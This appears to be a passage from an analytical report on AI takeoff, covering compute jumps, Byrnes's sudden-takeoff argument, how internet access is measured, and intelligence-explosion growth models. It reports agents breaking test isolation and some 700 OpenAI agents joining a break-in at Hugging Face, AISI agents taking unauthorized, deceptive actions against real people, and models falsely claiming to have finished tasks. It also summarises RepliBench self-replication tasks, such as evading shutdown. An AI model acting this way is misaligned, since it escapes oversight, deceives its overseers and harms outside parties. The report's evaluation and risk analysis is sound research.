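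In December 2013, the London company DeepMind described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen and beat an expert player at three. Google bought DeepMind the next month. By February 2015, an improved version performed at least 75 percent as well as a professional games tester on 29 of 49 games. DeepMind had changed the algorithm in between, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Google's money and machines.

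Later that year DeepMind ran the 2015 algorithm on a large distributed system based on Google's software. The distributed version beat the single-machine version on 41 of the 49 games, and on most games it matched the earlier results in about a tenth of the time. The extra hardware helped, but the program still only played Atari games.

DeepSeek had published its methods, so in 2025 large companies could use them without buying anything. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, started from an algorithm resembling DeepSeek's GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their final recipe reached a ceiling of 61 percent, higher than their version of DeepSeek's recipe. They took its loss function and precision fix from MiniMax, another Chinese company. Tian and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial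 technology company, used many small experts, as DeepSeek does.

These gains were measured in experiments. The Meta study mostly used an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Neither study compares a company's main commercial model before and after the company adopted DeepSeek's methods, so neither shows how much those methods improved frontier models.

**SpaceX and Cursor.** Cursor makes a popular AI programming tool and trained its own coding models, called Composer. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI. Cursor said its training had been "bottlenecked by compute". Futurum Group's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* (2026) reports that SpaceX got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, or to pay $10 billion for continued collaboration. The purchase closed in August.

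Cursor and SpaceX were both behind the leaders in coding before their first joint model. Cursor's Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding tests, after models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, admitted that its Grok model "is currently behind in coding", according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX partners with Cursor to expand AI coding efforts*.

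In June, Cursor's chief executive described a new model with 1.5 trillion parameters, trained from scratch on more than 100,000 chips, according to 智东西's Chinese-language report *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026). In July the companies released Grok 4.5. Musk called it "Opus-class", after a line of Anthropic models, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that SpaceXAI did not claim to beat its rivals' largest and latest models. Two more versions followed. The table takes Grok 4.5's scores from *Model Drop* and the rest from Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, and includes Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

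| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1, software engineering | 53% | 65.2% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, long command-line tasks | – | 20.3% | 37.6% | 57.9% | 37.3% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, legal work | – | 15.8% | 19.6% | 6.7% | 2.5% |

The results fit the worked example fairly well. SpaceXAI and Cursor caught up on software engineering and did better than both rivals on legal work, but they made no general leap past the frontier and stayed far behind Fable 5.1 on long command-line tasks.

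We also can't tell from the scores how much the extra compute contributed. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the model was trained on trillions of tokens of data from Cursor's users, along with new practice problems for reinforcement learning. Grok 4.7 then used a larger starting model and a longer training run than Grok 4.6. To separate the causes, someone would have to train a model with Composer's recipe on SpaceX's chips without these changes, and train a Grok model of the same size without Cursor's data. Cursor also disclosed that part of its code had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an unfair advantage on the company's own benchmark.

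Claims about the hardware need the same care. When the sale closed, Cursor (2026) said it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". But eight months earlier, by Epoch AI's estimates, SpaceXAI had the fewest chips of the five largest American developers.

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, reports that Nvidia agreed in August to license Poolside's model-building software and offer jobs to 109 of its staff. Nvidia would also invest $1 billion in the remaining company. Poolside told investors that the deal was not an acquisition. The license is non-exclusive, so other companies could license the same software.

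The price shows that Nvidia expects the software and staff to be valuable. That value might come from saving engineers' time or helping to sell chips, and neither would require a more capable model. The reported terms include no test results from before or after the deal, so this case provides no evidence of a capability gain yet.

### Byrnes's argument for a sudden gain from a small group

In all these cases, either the small company used broadly the same kind of AI as its competitors, or the resulting program had narrow abilities. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects something very different, arguing in *Foom & Doom 1* that a small group could discover a new kind of AI that goes from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, and possibly within a single training run.

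Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex, its outer layer, as a mostly uniform learning system that starts out knowing very little. The design has to be simple enough for our genes to specify, yet people with that design invented farming, science and computers. He concludes that there must be a fairly simple method of general learning that nobody has found yet. He also believes that language models lack it and will never reach superintelligence, however much compute developers add.

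Several estimates make the takeoff sharp:

- Training an AI of human ability would take about as much hardware as one gaming computer's graphics chip, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022.
- Getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. For comparison, he cites an estimate of millions of person-years from *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models.
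- Each full training run would last perhaps a couple of weeks.

The second estimate depends on how the AI learns. Language models gain abilities quickly by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks this leaves them stuck near existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes expects most of the difficulty to come before such a system seems useful. After that, the inventors could make it faster and larger and run more copies with little extra work. So many chips already exist that he expects there to be enough for hundreds of millions of these AIs. That would be an enormous compute overhang, and the takeoff would be sharp even without recursive self-improvement.

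If Byrnes is right, the threefold calculation fails because the new system can do things the old one could not do at any scale. The inventors also might not need a large company.

The usual objection is that someone would already have found anything so profitable. Byrnes admits that such breakthroughs are rare but gives Bitcoin, wheeled suitcases and arguably nuclear chain reactions as examples. He compared the missing method to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that stayed unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. People have since proved it with AI, in November 2026. The comparison still shows that a valuable idea can stay hidden for a long time, but the proof suggests that existing AI could help find the new method. If so, the large laboratories with the best systems might well find it first. Byrnes doubts that language models will do more than assist, and says that even if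 they made the discovery, the dangerous period would come afterward.

Language models have also advanced further than Byrnes's account would suggest. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem without a human proof to imitate, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't go beyond existing knowledge. But Byrnes's test is whether an AI could start a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help, and a mathematical proof doesn't settle that.

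Paul Christiano's argument about easy improvements also applies to extra speed, size and copies. Developers would probably use these before the AI reaches human level, to make up for its weaknesses, which would make progress more gradual. Byrnes replies that something would have to slow progress down after the AI became impressive but before it became superintelligent, and he can't see what that would be. His reply is weak because it's hard to predict the bottlenecks of a system that nobody has built. For example, such an AI might need long experience of the real world, which would be hard to compress into two weeks.

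The compute estimate is the least certain part. Byrnes calls it a guess based on his views about what the brain computes. He points to the different scaling curves of LSTMs and Transformers as a sign that a new method could scale differently too. That's reasonable, but the Transformer's advantage was smallest at small scale, where his scenario requires a large one. The brain shows that efficient general learning is physically possible, but not that a small team could find the method soon or that 30 person-years would be enough to perfect it.

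### Early signs to watch for

Byrnes thinks that a new kind of AI may look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous, so an assessor cannot count on a long warning. These signs should still raise the probability of a sudden gain:

- A small team matches a well-tuned standard method on a familiar problem with a hundredth or a thousandth of the compute. A threefold saving is ordinary progress.
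- The saving grows over at least three sizes of run, and the curve correctly predicts a fourth.
- The method makes steady progress on tasks where the old one has stayed flat through several tenfold increases in compute.
- The same system learns unrelated skills, such as programming and controlling a robot, without a redesign for each.
- Outsiders reproduce the result on their own chips.
- The team suddenly stops publishing, or a large company hires it or gives it far more compute.

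The last sign is weak evidence on its own, because companies also make such deals for ordinary business reasons. It becomes much more important if the technical signs are already there.

One company to watch is Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup led by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes it as an "anti-LLM" (large language model) developer that aims to build "superlearners" through reinforcement learning. This is close to the kind of research that worries Byrnes. But the company has arranged to use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips through Google, so it evidently expects to need much more than a gaming computer. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the same method at several sizes with a well-tuned language model given equal compute.

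## Measuring what internet access adds

An assessor can express extra chips or a better training method as a multiple of effective compute, but internet access has no such unit. Its value depends on what the owner lets the system do online. Splitting access into reading, using and acting helps, because a system can gain a lot from one and nothing from another. For example, an assistant that can open web pages but has no way to pay can read about renting a server but can't rent one.

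| Kind of access | What the system gets | How to measure the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Facts and documents | Ask about old, new and private information separately |
| Using | Search, software and other online services | Run the same tasks with the tools on and off |
| Acting | Accounts, money, messages to people, rented computers | Have the system try to obtain them in a closed environment |

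### Why reading the internet is no longer a sudden gain

In Bostrom's content overhang, a system that knows very little reads and masters a great library within weeks. Katja Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' account of the ten historical jumps, asked why such a system wouldn't have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read. Even if developers had left all that text unused, the gain from reading it would happen only once.

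This reply has held up well. Language models learned to read by training on much of the public web, so none could read well before seeing that text. A model might still gain some missing ability that lets it suddenly make full use of the text, but then the ability would cause the jump, rather than access to the text. Today's models didn't develop that way, since their loss fell smoothly as compute grew.

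A model also gains much less from reading after training than from reading during it. Training text changes the model's parameters, so the knowledge stays. A finished model that opens a web page only holds the text in its context window, the working memory for one task. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a maximum window of a million tokens, which is about 750,000 words, or seven or eight long novels. The model loses this text when the task ends, unless the system saved notes or the developer trains on it, whereas Bostrom's reader kept the whole library. Internet access lets a finished model look things up, but teaching it a library's worth of new knowledge would take another round of training, which requires more compute and time.

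An AI may need experience of its own rather than more existing text. People learn much of a trade from practice and setbacks, and books convey those lessons poorly. Text about a world without the AI also contains little about what happens when the AI acts.

### New, private and interactive information

Some information, such as anything published after training ended, can't have been in the training data. A model will fail nearly every question about last week's news without internet access, but may answer nearly all of them with it. The measured gain is enormous, but it reflects only information that anyone with a browser could look up.

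An internet connection doesn't give an AI system access to private information such as company records, email, unpublished results and paid databases. The owner has to grant access, and the gain then depends on what the information contains.

Interactive information is created only in response to the system's actions, such as the output of a program it has just written or a person's reply to its message. This kind of information comes closest to practical experience, but it arrives only as fast as the outside world responds. A model can read a report on an experiment in seconds, but the results of a new experiment may take a month.

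The result of a reading test can depend heavily on its mix of questions. Suppose internet access adds 3 points on old public facts and 80 points on events of the past month. If a tenth of the questions are about recent events, the measured gain is about 11 points. If half are, it is 41.5 points. An assessor should therefore report the gain on each kind of question separately.

It's also hard to be sure a question is new. ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, takes its questions from the summaries of recent papers. On 49 problems from June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, scored 91.33 percent without tools and 93.88 percent with them. It tried each problem four times, so the difference is five correct answers out of 196. Anthropic says the training data may include some of the June summaries, but it hasn't checked. If the data does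 include them, the model was trained on part of what a search could have found, and the test understates the value of access.

### The same tasks with tools and without

A paired experiment is the best way to measure what a system gains from internet access. The assessor gives the same model the same tasks, instructions and token budget, once with access and once without, and compares the results task by task. Access can also worsen results, for example when a model follows an inaccurate web page instead of its own correct reasoning.

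Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks both ways. It solves 90 of them only with access and 50 only without. Then

gain = (90 − 50) ÷ 1,000 = 4 percentage points

standard error ≈ √(90 + 50) ÷ 1,000 = 1.2 percentage points

The true gain is probably between about 2 and 6 points. If the assessor had used a different set of 1,000 tasks for each condition, with success rates around 60 percent, the standard error of the gain would have been 2.2 points, and a measured gain of 4 points could easily have been luck.

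Developers often publish results with and without tools for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions across dozens of subjects. The first three rows of the table come from a comparison in R&D World (2026), and the rest from Anthropic's September system card. The last column gives the gain as a share of the questions missed without tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of misses |
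|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

Gains of 4 to 11 points are useful but modest. McFadyen and colleagues gained about 12 points on the same exam by raising the token budget. But the exam was designed to exclude questions that a quick search would answer, so internet access probably helps more with ordinary factual work.

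Small differences in the table mean little, because the same model's score can apparently differ by a point between reports. R&D World gives 59.0 and 64.5 percent for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. Both figures are about a point higher than those Anthropic published for the model in September. An assessor therefore shouldn't make much of a one-point gain from access.

Nor do the gains come from the internet alone. In Anthropic's tests, the condition with tools switched on web search, page retrieval and code execution together. Separating them takes four runs instead of two. Here are some invented scores:

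| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| **No code** | 50% | 57% |
| **Code** | 54% | 60% |

Search adds 7 points by itself but only 6 if the model can already run code. A developer who published only the scores with neither tool (50) and with both (60) could lead readers to attribute all 10 points to internet access.

Internet access also tends to increase the compute a model uses, because the model has to process whatever it finds. Anthropic limited the exam runs to a million tokens each and plotted scores with and without tools against the average cost per question. Comparing the two at equal cost is fairer than comparing their highest scores.

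Some benchmarks are meant to be run only with internet access. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, and R&D World lists scores of 88.0 percent for one Mythos 5 agent and 93.3 percent for several working together. These scores measure how well the model searches. Measuring how much searching adds would also require testing how many of the questions the model can answer without it. The 5.3-point difference between the two scores comes from running more agents, so it counts as a gain from compute.

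The value of tools also changes over time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best models in a minimal setup with outside developers' best agents on a software engineering benchmark. In late 2024 the agents' average success rate was almost 40 percent higher. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI couldn't tell whether models now need less help, the benchmark has become too easy, or developers haven't caught up with the newest models.

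### Finding the answer online instead of solving the task

The biggest error in these experiments is to count a problem as solved when the model found the answer online. People discuss popular benchmarks in papers, forums and code repositories, so a model with a search engine can come across the solutions without looking for them. Its score then depends partly on how widely people have discussed the benchmark.

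For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, both in search results and when the model tried to open pages. It then had another model, Claude Opus 5, read every transcript and flag any run in which the model seemed to have retrieved an answer from a source about the exam. Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong.

Marking answers the model found online as wrong gives a cautious estimate of the gain, since the model might have solved some of those tasks itself. Suppose a model solves 500 of 1,000 tasks without internet access and 600 with it, but found 70 of the 600 answers online. The gain is 10 percentage points if all 70 count as correct and 3 if they all count as wrong. If the model would have solved half of the 70 anyway, the real gain is 6.5 points. An assessor can narrow this range by rerunning the 70 tasks with the pages that contain the answers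 blocked.

Unpublished questions avoid most of the problem. Another option is a saved copy of the web from before the benchmark came out, which also lets someone repeat the test a year later under the same conditions. But a saved copy can't include new or interactive information, so the test covers only part of what the live internet provides.

### Whether more capable models gain more from access

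An argument related to Bostrom's concerns a "culture overhang". An AI in the Stone Age could have done little, however clever it was, because it would have had only stone tools and people who knew how to use them. The same AI would have had far more to work with in 1995, and would have more still today.

This is plausible, since a system with the right permissions can now rent a computer, hire a freelancer or call on another AI within minutes. But these services spread over decades, and developers connected each generation of models to them as it became useful, so a sudden gain requires something else to change abruptly.

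The argument is that an AI must reach a threshold of judgment before internet access helps it much. A system that can't tell good information from bad gets little from the web, however much it reads. A slightly better one picks out useful material, learns from it how to choose better, and keeps improving. Similarly, if copies of one person had the whole internet and a thousand years to study it, copies made at age 12 might produce nothing of value, while copies made at 19 might produce a great deal. Nobody knows whether the change between those ages would be gradual.

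If there is such a threshold, the gain from access should rise steeply once models pass it. In the exam results, the gain instead falls from 10.8 points to 4.1 as scores without tools rise from 41 to 61 percent. Better models miss fewer questions, so they have less room to improve, but the gain also falls as a share of the questions missed. The most likely reason is that better models already know more of what they would find by searching.

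This is fair evidence against a threshold within that range of ability, at least for short questions, though all six models may already be past one. The exam also can't show learning that builds on itself, because the model starts each question afresh. A closer test would let a model keep notes for several weeks while it worked on related problems, and compare it with a copy that could also keep notes but had no internet access. If the performance gap between them kept growing, the culture overhang would look much more credible.

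### Getting accounts, money and computers

Internet access that lets a system act could lead to a further jump in resources, since a system that can get money can rent more chips. The size of the jump depends on how much money it gets. At the $16,000 per chip per year implied by OpenAI's cloud spending, $1,000 rents an eight-chip server for just under three days. If each copy of the system needs eight chips, an extra copy would have to bring in about $350 a day to cover its rent.

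AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tests whether an AI agent could copy itself across the internet without human help. AISI worked backward from a successful copy and identified four necessary abilities:

- obtaining the model's own weights
- obtaining money or computing power
- installing itself on new machines
- keeping control of those machines without people shutting it down.

AISI then built 20 families of tasks to test them. In one, the agent has to open an account with Amazon's cloud service, including simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to set up a working copy of itself on a network of machines, and the copy has to be able to do the same. AISI ran the tasks in a closed environment and used imitations of payment companies and cloud providers where it could.

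The best of the seven models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest version of each task, it did so for nine families. This standard is generous because, if attempts are independent, a model with only a 7 percent chance on each will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. That success rate may be good enough when failures have no consequences, but a real bank or cloud provider might block an applicant after two or three.

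The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as navigating a cloud provider's website, choosing a suitable machine and sending cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at the identity checks that financial companies require, and they struggled to set up lasting copies of themselves or to get past realistic protections on model weights.

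AISI later reported results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent. They were still strongest at obtaining money and computers, and weakest at installing themselves and keeping control.

Every stage has to work for the whole sequence to succeed, so an average success rate of 60 percent across the stages doesn't mean a 60 percent chance of completing the sequence. The table shows three invented cases with four stages each, assuming the stages are independent.

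| Chance of success at each stage | Chance of completing all four |
|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 13% |
| 90%, 90%, 30%, 30% | 7% |
| 60% at each, with one retry allowed | 50% |

The second case has the same average as the first and is closer to the uneven pattern that AISI found. The third shows that an agent is far more likely to finish if it can fail without alerting anyone and try again.

Low scores can also mislead, because a model may be unwilling rather than unable to do a task. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they hadn't begun, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip steps that seemed unethical. AISI treats the benchmark mainly as a way to rule out danger. If a model can't do the component tasks, it probably can't replicate, but success on simplified tasks doesn't prove that it could replicate in the real world.

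These scores are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. AISI expected models to do much better on identity checks as image generators improved. An assessor shouldn't rely on any of the weak points found in 2025 without testing a current model. A person who lends an agent a verified account also removes the identity check, so a test of what a model can do unaided may be a poor guide to what it can do with a willing helper.

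### When a system has more access than intended

A paired experiment works only if internet access is fully off in the runs without it. If the model can still get outside information, its score in those runs goes up and the measured gain shrinks.

Anthropic found a problem like this in its own testing. It had given models a tool that seemed only to let them read web pages, but a model could also use it to access other people's services and run its own code outside the test environment. Anthropic switched to a tool that opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.

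A much more serious case occurred in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI then said it would restrict internet access and isolate its test environments more thoroughly.

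Agents can also use internet access in ways that the people granting it didn't expect. In the same month, AISI gave agents open internet access during a cybersecurity test, partly so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents used that access for unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations, including attempts to deceive them. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm. It had deliberately switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the test conditions differed from those ordinary users get.

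Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None were among the 44 runs with other models. These aren't reliable rates, because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. It now requires a reason for granting internet access in a test, instead of allowing it by default.

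For each system, an assessor should keep separate lists of the access its owner meant to give it and the access it actually has. To make the second list, the assessor has to try to reach the outside from within the system's environment and examine its network traffic, because the settings only record what somebody intended.

### Changes in permissions and budgets

In the original scenarios, an AI suddenly gained internet access for the first time. That is now rare for models in public use, which often come with search and other tools. More often, an owner lets a connected system do something new, such as send email without approval, log in to a company's database or make purchases.

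People seem to be granting more of these powers. AISI examined over 1,000 publicly listed connectors that link AI agents to financial tools, and sorted them into five levels by how much they let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents carry out transactions as well as read and analyze data. The listings don't show whether the connectors worked as advertised or how many people used them.

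Budgets can change just as easily. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, reading 100 web pages of 5,000 tokens each costs $4. If an owner raises an agent's limit from $10 to $1,000, the most it can write immediately rises a hundredfold, from 250,000 tokens to 25 million.

The paired experiment works for these changes too. An assessor can give an agent the same job with a $10 limit and a $1,000 limit, each with and without permission to buy things without asking, and compare the four results. The combination may matter more than either change alone, because a large budget is of little use to an agent that has to ask before every purchase. These runs measure what the agent can do, but not how it will behave with powers it has never had before.

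## Testing whether a one-off gain leads to continuing acceleration

A jump in resources lets an AI system do more work and, if it works on its own design, improve faster. How much that matters depends on whether the improvement then keeps speeding up. Yudkowsky thought extra computers could take a slowly improving AI "from subcritical to supercritical", like a pile of uranium that starts a growing chain reaction once it is large enough.

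### Why adding compute differs from adding uranium

Adding uranium to a pile can turn a dying chain reaction into a growing one. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms or escape through the surface of the pile. A bigger pile has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes and each split causes more further splits. Over 100 generations of splits, a reaction that shrinks by 2 percent per generation falls to 13 percent of its original size, while one that grows by 2 percent per generation becomes seven times as large.

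A simple growth model shows whether compute can do the same for AI:

rate of software improvement = constant × C^ε × A^φ

C is compute and A is the level of the software. The exponent ε (epsilon) determines how strongly extra compute speeds up the work, and φ (phi) determines how strongly better software speeds up the next improvement.

Yudkowsky guesses that 10,000 times the compute would cut fifty years of planned changes to five, which implies an ε of 0.25. The table shows how long the first four doublings of the software's level would take, assuming that those planned changes amount to one doubling.

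| φ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years per doubling, original compute | Years per doubling, 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 50, 71, 100, 141 | 5, 7, 10, 14 |
| 1 | The same | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 50, 35, 25, 18 | 5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.8 |

The extra compute lets the software reach each level in a tenth of the time and changes nothing else. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls over time with or without the extra compute. If φ is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. If φ is above 1, growth accelerates until the software level becomes infinite, after 171 years on the original computers or 17 years with the extra compute. A real system would reach some limit first.

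In this model, compute corresponds to the speed of the neutrons and φ to the size of the pile. If the pile is too small, faster neutrons only make the reaction die out sooner.

The model already includes Yudkowsky's point that each improvement would run on far more hardware. A 1 percent improvement in software speeds up further improvement by about φ percent on either set of computers.

A tenfold increase in compute has a much smaller effect than Yudkowsky's 10,000-fold increase. If ε is 0.25, the tenfold increase makes improvement 1.8 times as fast, so fifty years of work takes 28 years.

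### When extra compute could start an explosion

The comparison with uranium works if φ itself depends on compute, because a jump in resources can then turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. Suppose φ is 0.8 on the original thousand processors and 1.2 on ten million. On the original thousand, successive doublings take 50, 57, 66 and 76 years. On ten million, they take 5, 4.4, 3.8 and 3.3 years, and growth becomes infinite after 39 years.

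The Transformer's advantage over older networks grew with compute, which is some evidence that returns could rise with scale. Forethought also points out that researchers have found easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, because nobody had designed algorithms for that scale before. A resource jump could make more of these improvements available, but they would eventually run out, so φ would probably rise only for a while.

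Extra compute could also take a system past the threshold at which AI can do the research itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a common economic model from which the effect on φ follows:

φ when a fixed number of people do the research = 1 − β

φ when AI does the research = 1 − β + λ

β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as software advances. λ measures how well research divides among many workers, as it did for parallel copies. It appears in the second line because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

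With β at 0.4 and λ at 0.6, φ is 0.6 while people do the research, and each doubling takes 1.3 times as long as the last. When AI takes over, φ rises to 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If a model fell just short of being able to do the research, and ten times the training compute would make it good enough, that increase would start an explosion. Another tenfold increase afterward would only speed it up. If λ were 0.3, automation would raise φ only to 0.9, and growth would still slow.

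Yudkowsky expected such a threshold when an AI could work on AI theory the way human researchers do. But companies are automating research one task at a time, so any rise in φ is likely to be more gradual than in this example.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson made an influential early attempt to quantify the process in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them.

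Davidson's best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute in training, but he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. Human investment alone would close a 10,000-fold gap in about eight years. AI's help with research and the economy would cut the time to five years, and the median across many simulations was about three. A tenth of the simulated takeoffs lasted less than 0.8 years, and a tenth more than 12.5.

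The takeoffs of less than a year came mostly from simulations in which the gap was small and the largest training run used only a small share of the world's chips. A developer could then cross most of the gap just by using more chips. A sudden tenfold increase in compute crosses all of a tenfold gap, but it covers only one of the four factors of ten in a 10,000-fold gap and saves about two of the eight years.

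The model's weakest input was the size of the gap, which Davidson based on loose evidence from biology and machine learning. Later models mostly avoid this input by estimating whether AI progress would speed up by itself with compute fixed. They also rely more on measurements of actual AI progress. Davidson co-wrote one of the first of these later models for Forethought in 2025.

### How quickly research gets harder

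Forethought measures the returns to software research with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

For example, suppose one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the work triples each time while the number of AIs only doubles. If the next two take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continues, all the doublings, including the first, take only eight months in total.

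With ten times the hardware, there would be ten AIs at the start. All the times in both cases would be a tenth as long, but the slowing case would still slow down.

Estimates of r vary by field. Forethought cites central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. It puts r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4, partly because efficiency figures leave out new abilities. But past researchers had more compute for experiments each year, so Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed, which is consistent with a one-off gain either leading to continuing acceleration or not.

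Growth that slows over time can still be fast at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in ten months, so an assessor who finds that r is below 1 shouldn't conclude that the gains will be small.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. In their calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Two of the three estimates have ranges that extend well below 1, so the data are also consistent with progress fading.

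The calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the time from a year and a half to about 23 months.

With a λ of 1, a tenfold increase in compute at the start would shrink those 23 months to 2.3. This prediction is hard to believe because 2.3 months is shorter than many training runs, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Their calculation leaves out limits from training time, data and experiments.

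### Whether experiments need more and more compute

AI researchers need ideas and the chips to test them. If a laboratory suddenly has a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more compute for experiments, the researchers might choose their tests more carefully, or most of them might have to wait. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, the lack of compute eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

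Suppose researchers and compute start out equally important and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold. Useful research effort then rises

- about 35 times if σ is 2.58
- about 2 times if σ is 0.5
- not at all if σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that if this number, σ, is above 1, an explosion happens when λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if software improvements get easier to find over time, which they consider fairly implausible.

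They estimated σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheap relative to wages, compute and workers are probably good substitutes. This gave a σ of 2.58, which allows an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different assumption, that research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model:

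number of near-frontier experiments ∝ research compute ÷ training compute

Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

The results differ because the two versions measure the price of different things. The first uses the price of a single operation, which fell sharply compared with wages. The second uses the price of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so fast. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first, this looks like a switch to something cheaper. In the second, it suggests that companies couldn't do without compute, since they spent more on it even as it became more expensive.

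We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the main quantities in the second version. The first version's result depends on how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, σ fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

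The main disagreement is about how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Forethought thinks small experiments may be enough, since OpenAI used them to predict some of GPT-4's properties. It also expects AI researchers to learn more from each experiment. However, predicting how one method scales is easier than predicting which of two methods will work better at full size, and the advantage of some new optimizers shrinks as models grow. Better algorithms don't necessarily help. They let researchers run the same experiment with less compute, but if a company uses the saved compute to train a larger model, the next near-frontier experiment has to be larger too.

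A tenfold increase in compute relieves this bottleneck once, if the company uses it for experiments. If σ is close to zero and AI researchers are plentiful, ten times the experiments could make research up to ten times as fast, after which research would again depend on the supply of compute. But if the company also makes its training runs ten times as large, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before, so research gets no faster, though the new model may be better.

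### Why an explosion happens in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations

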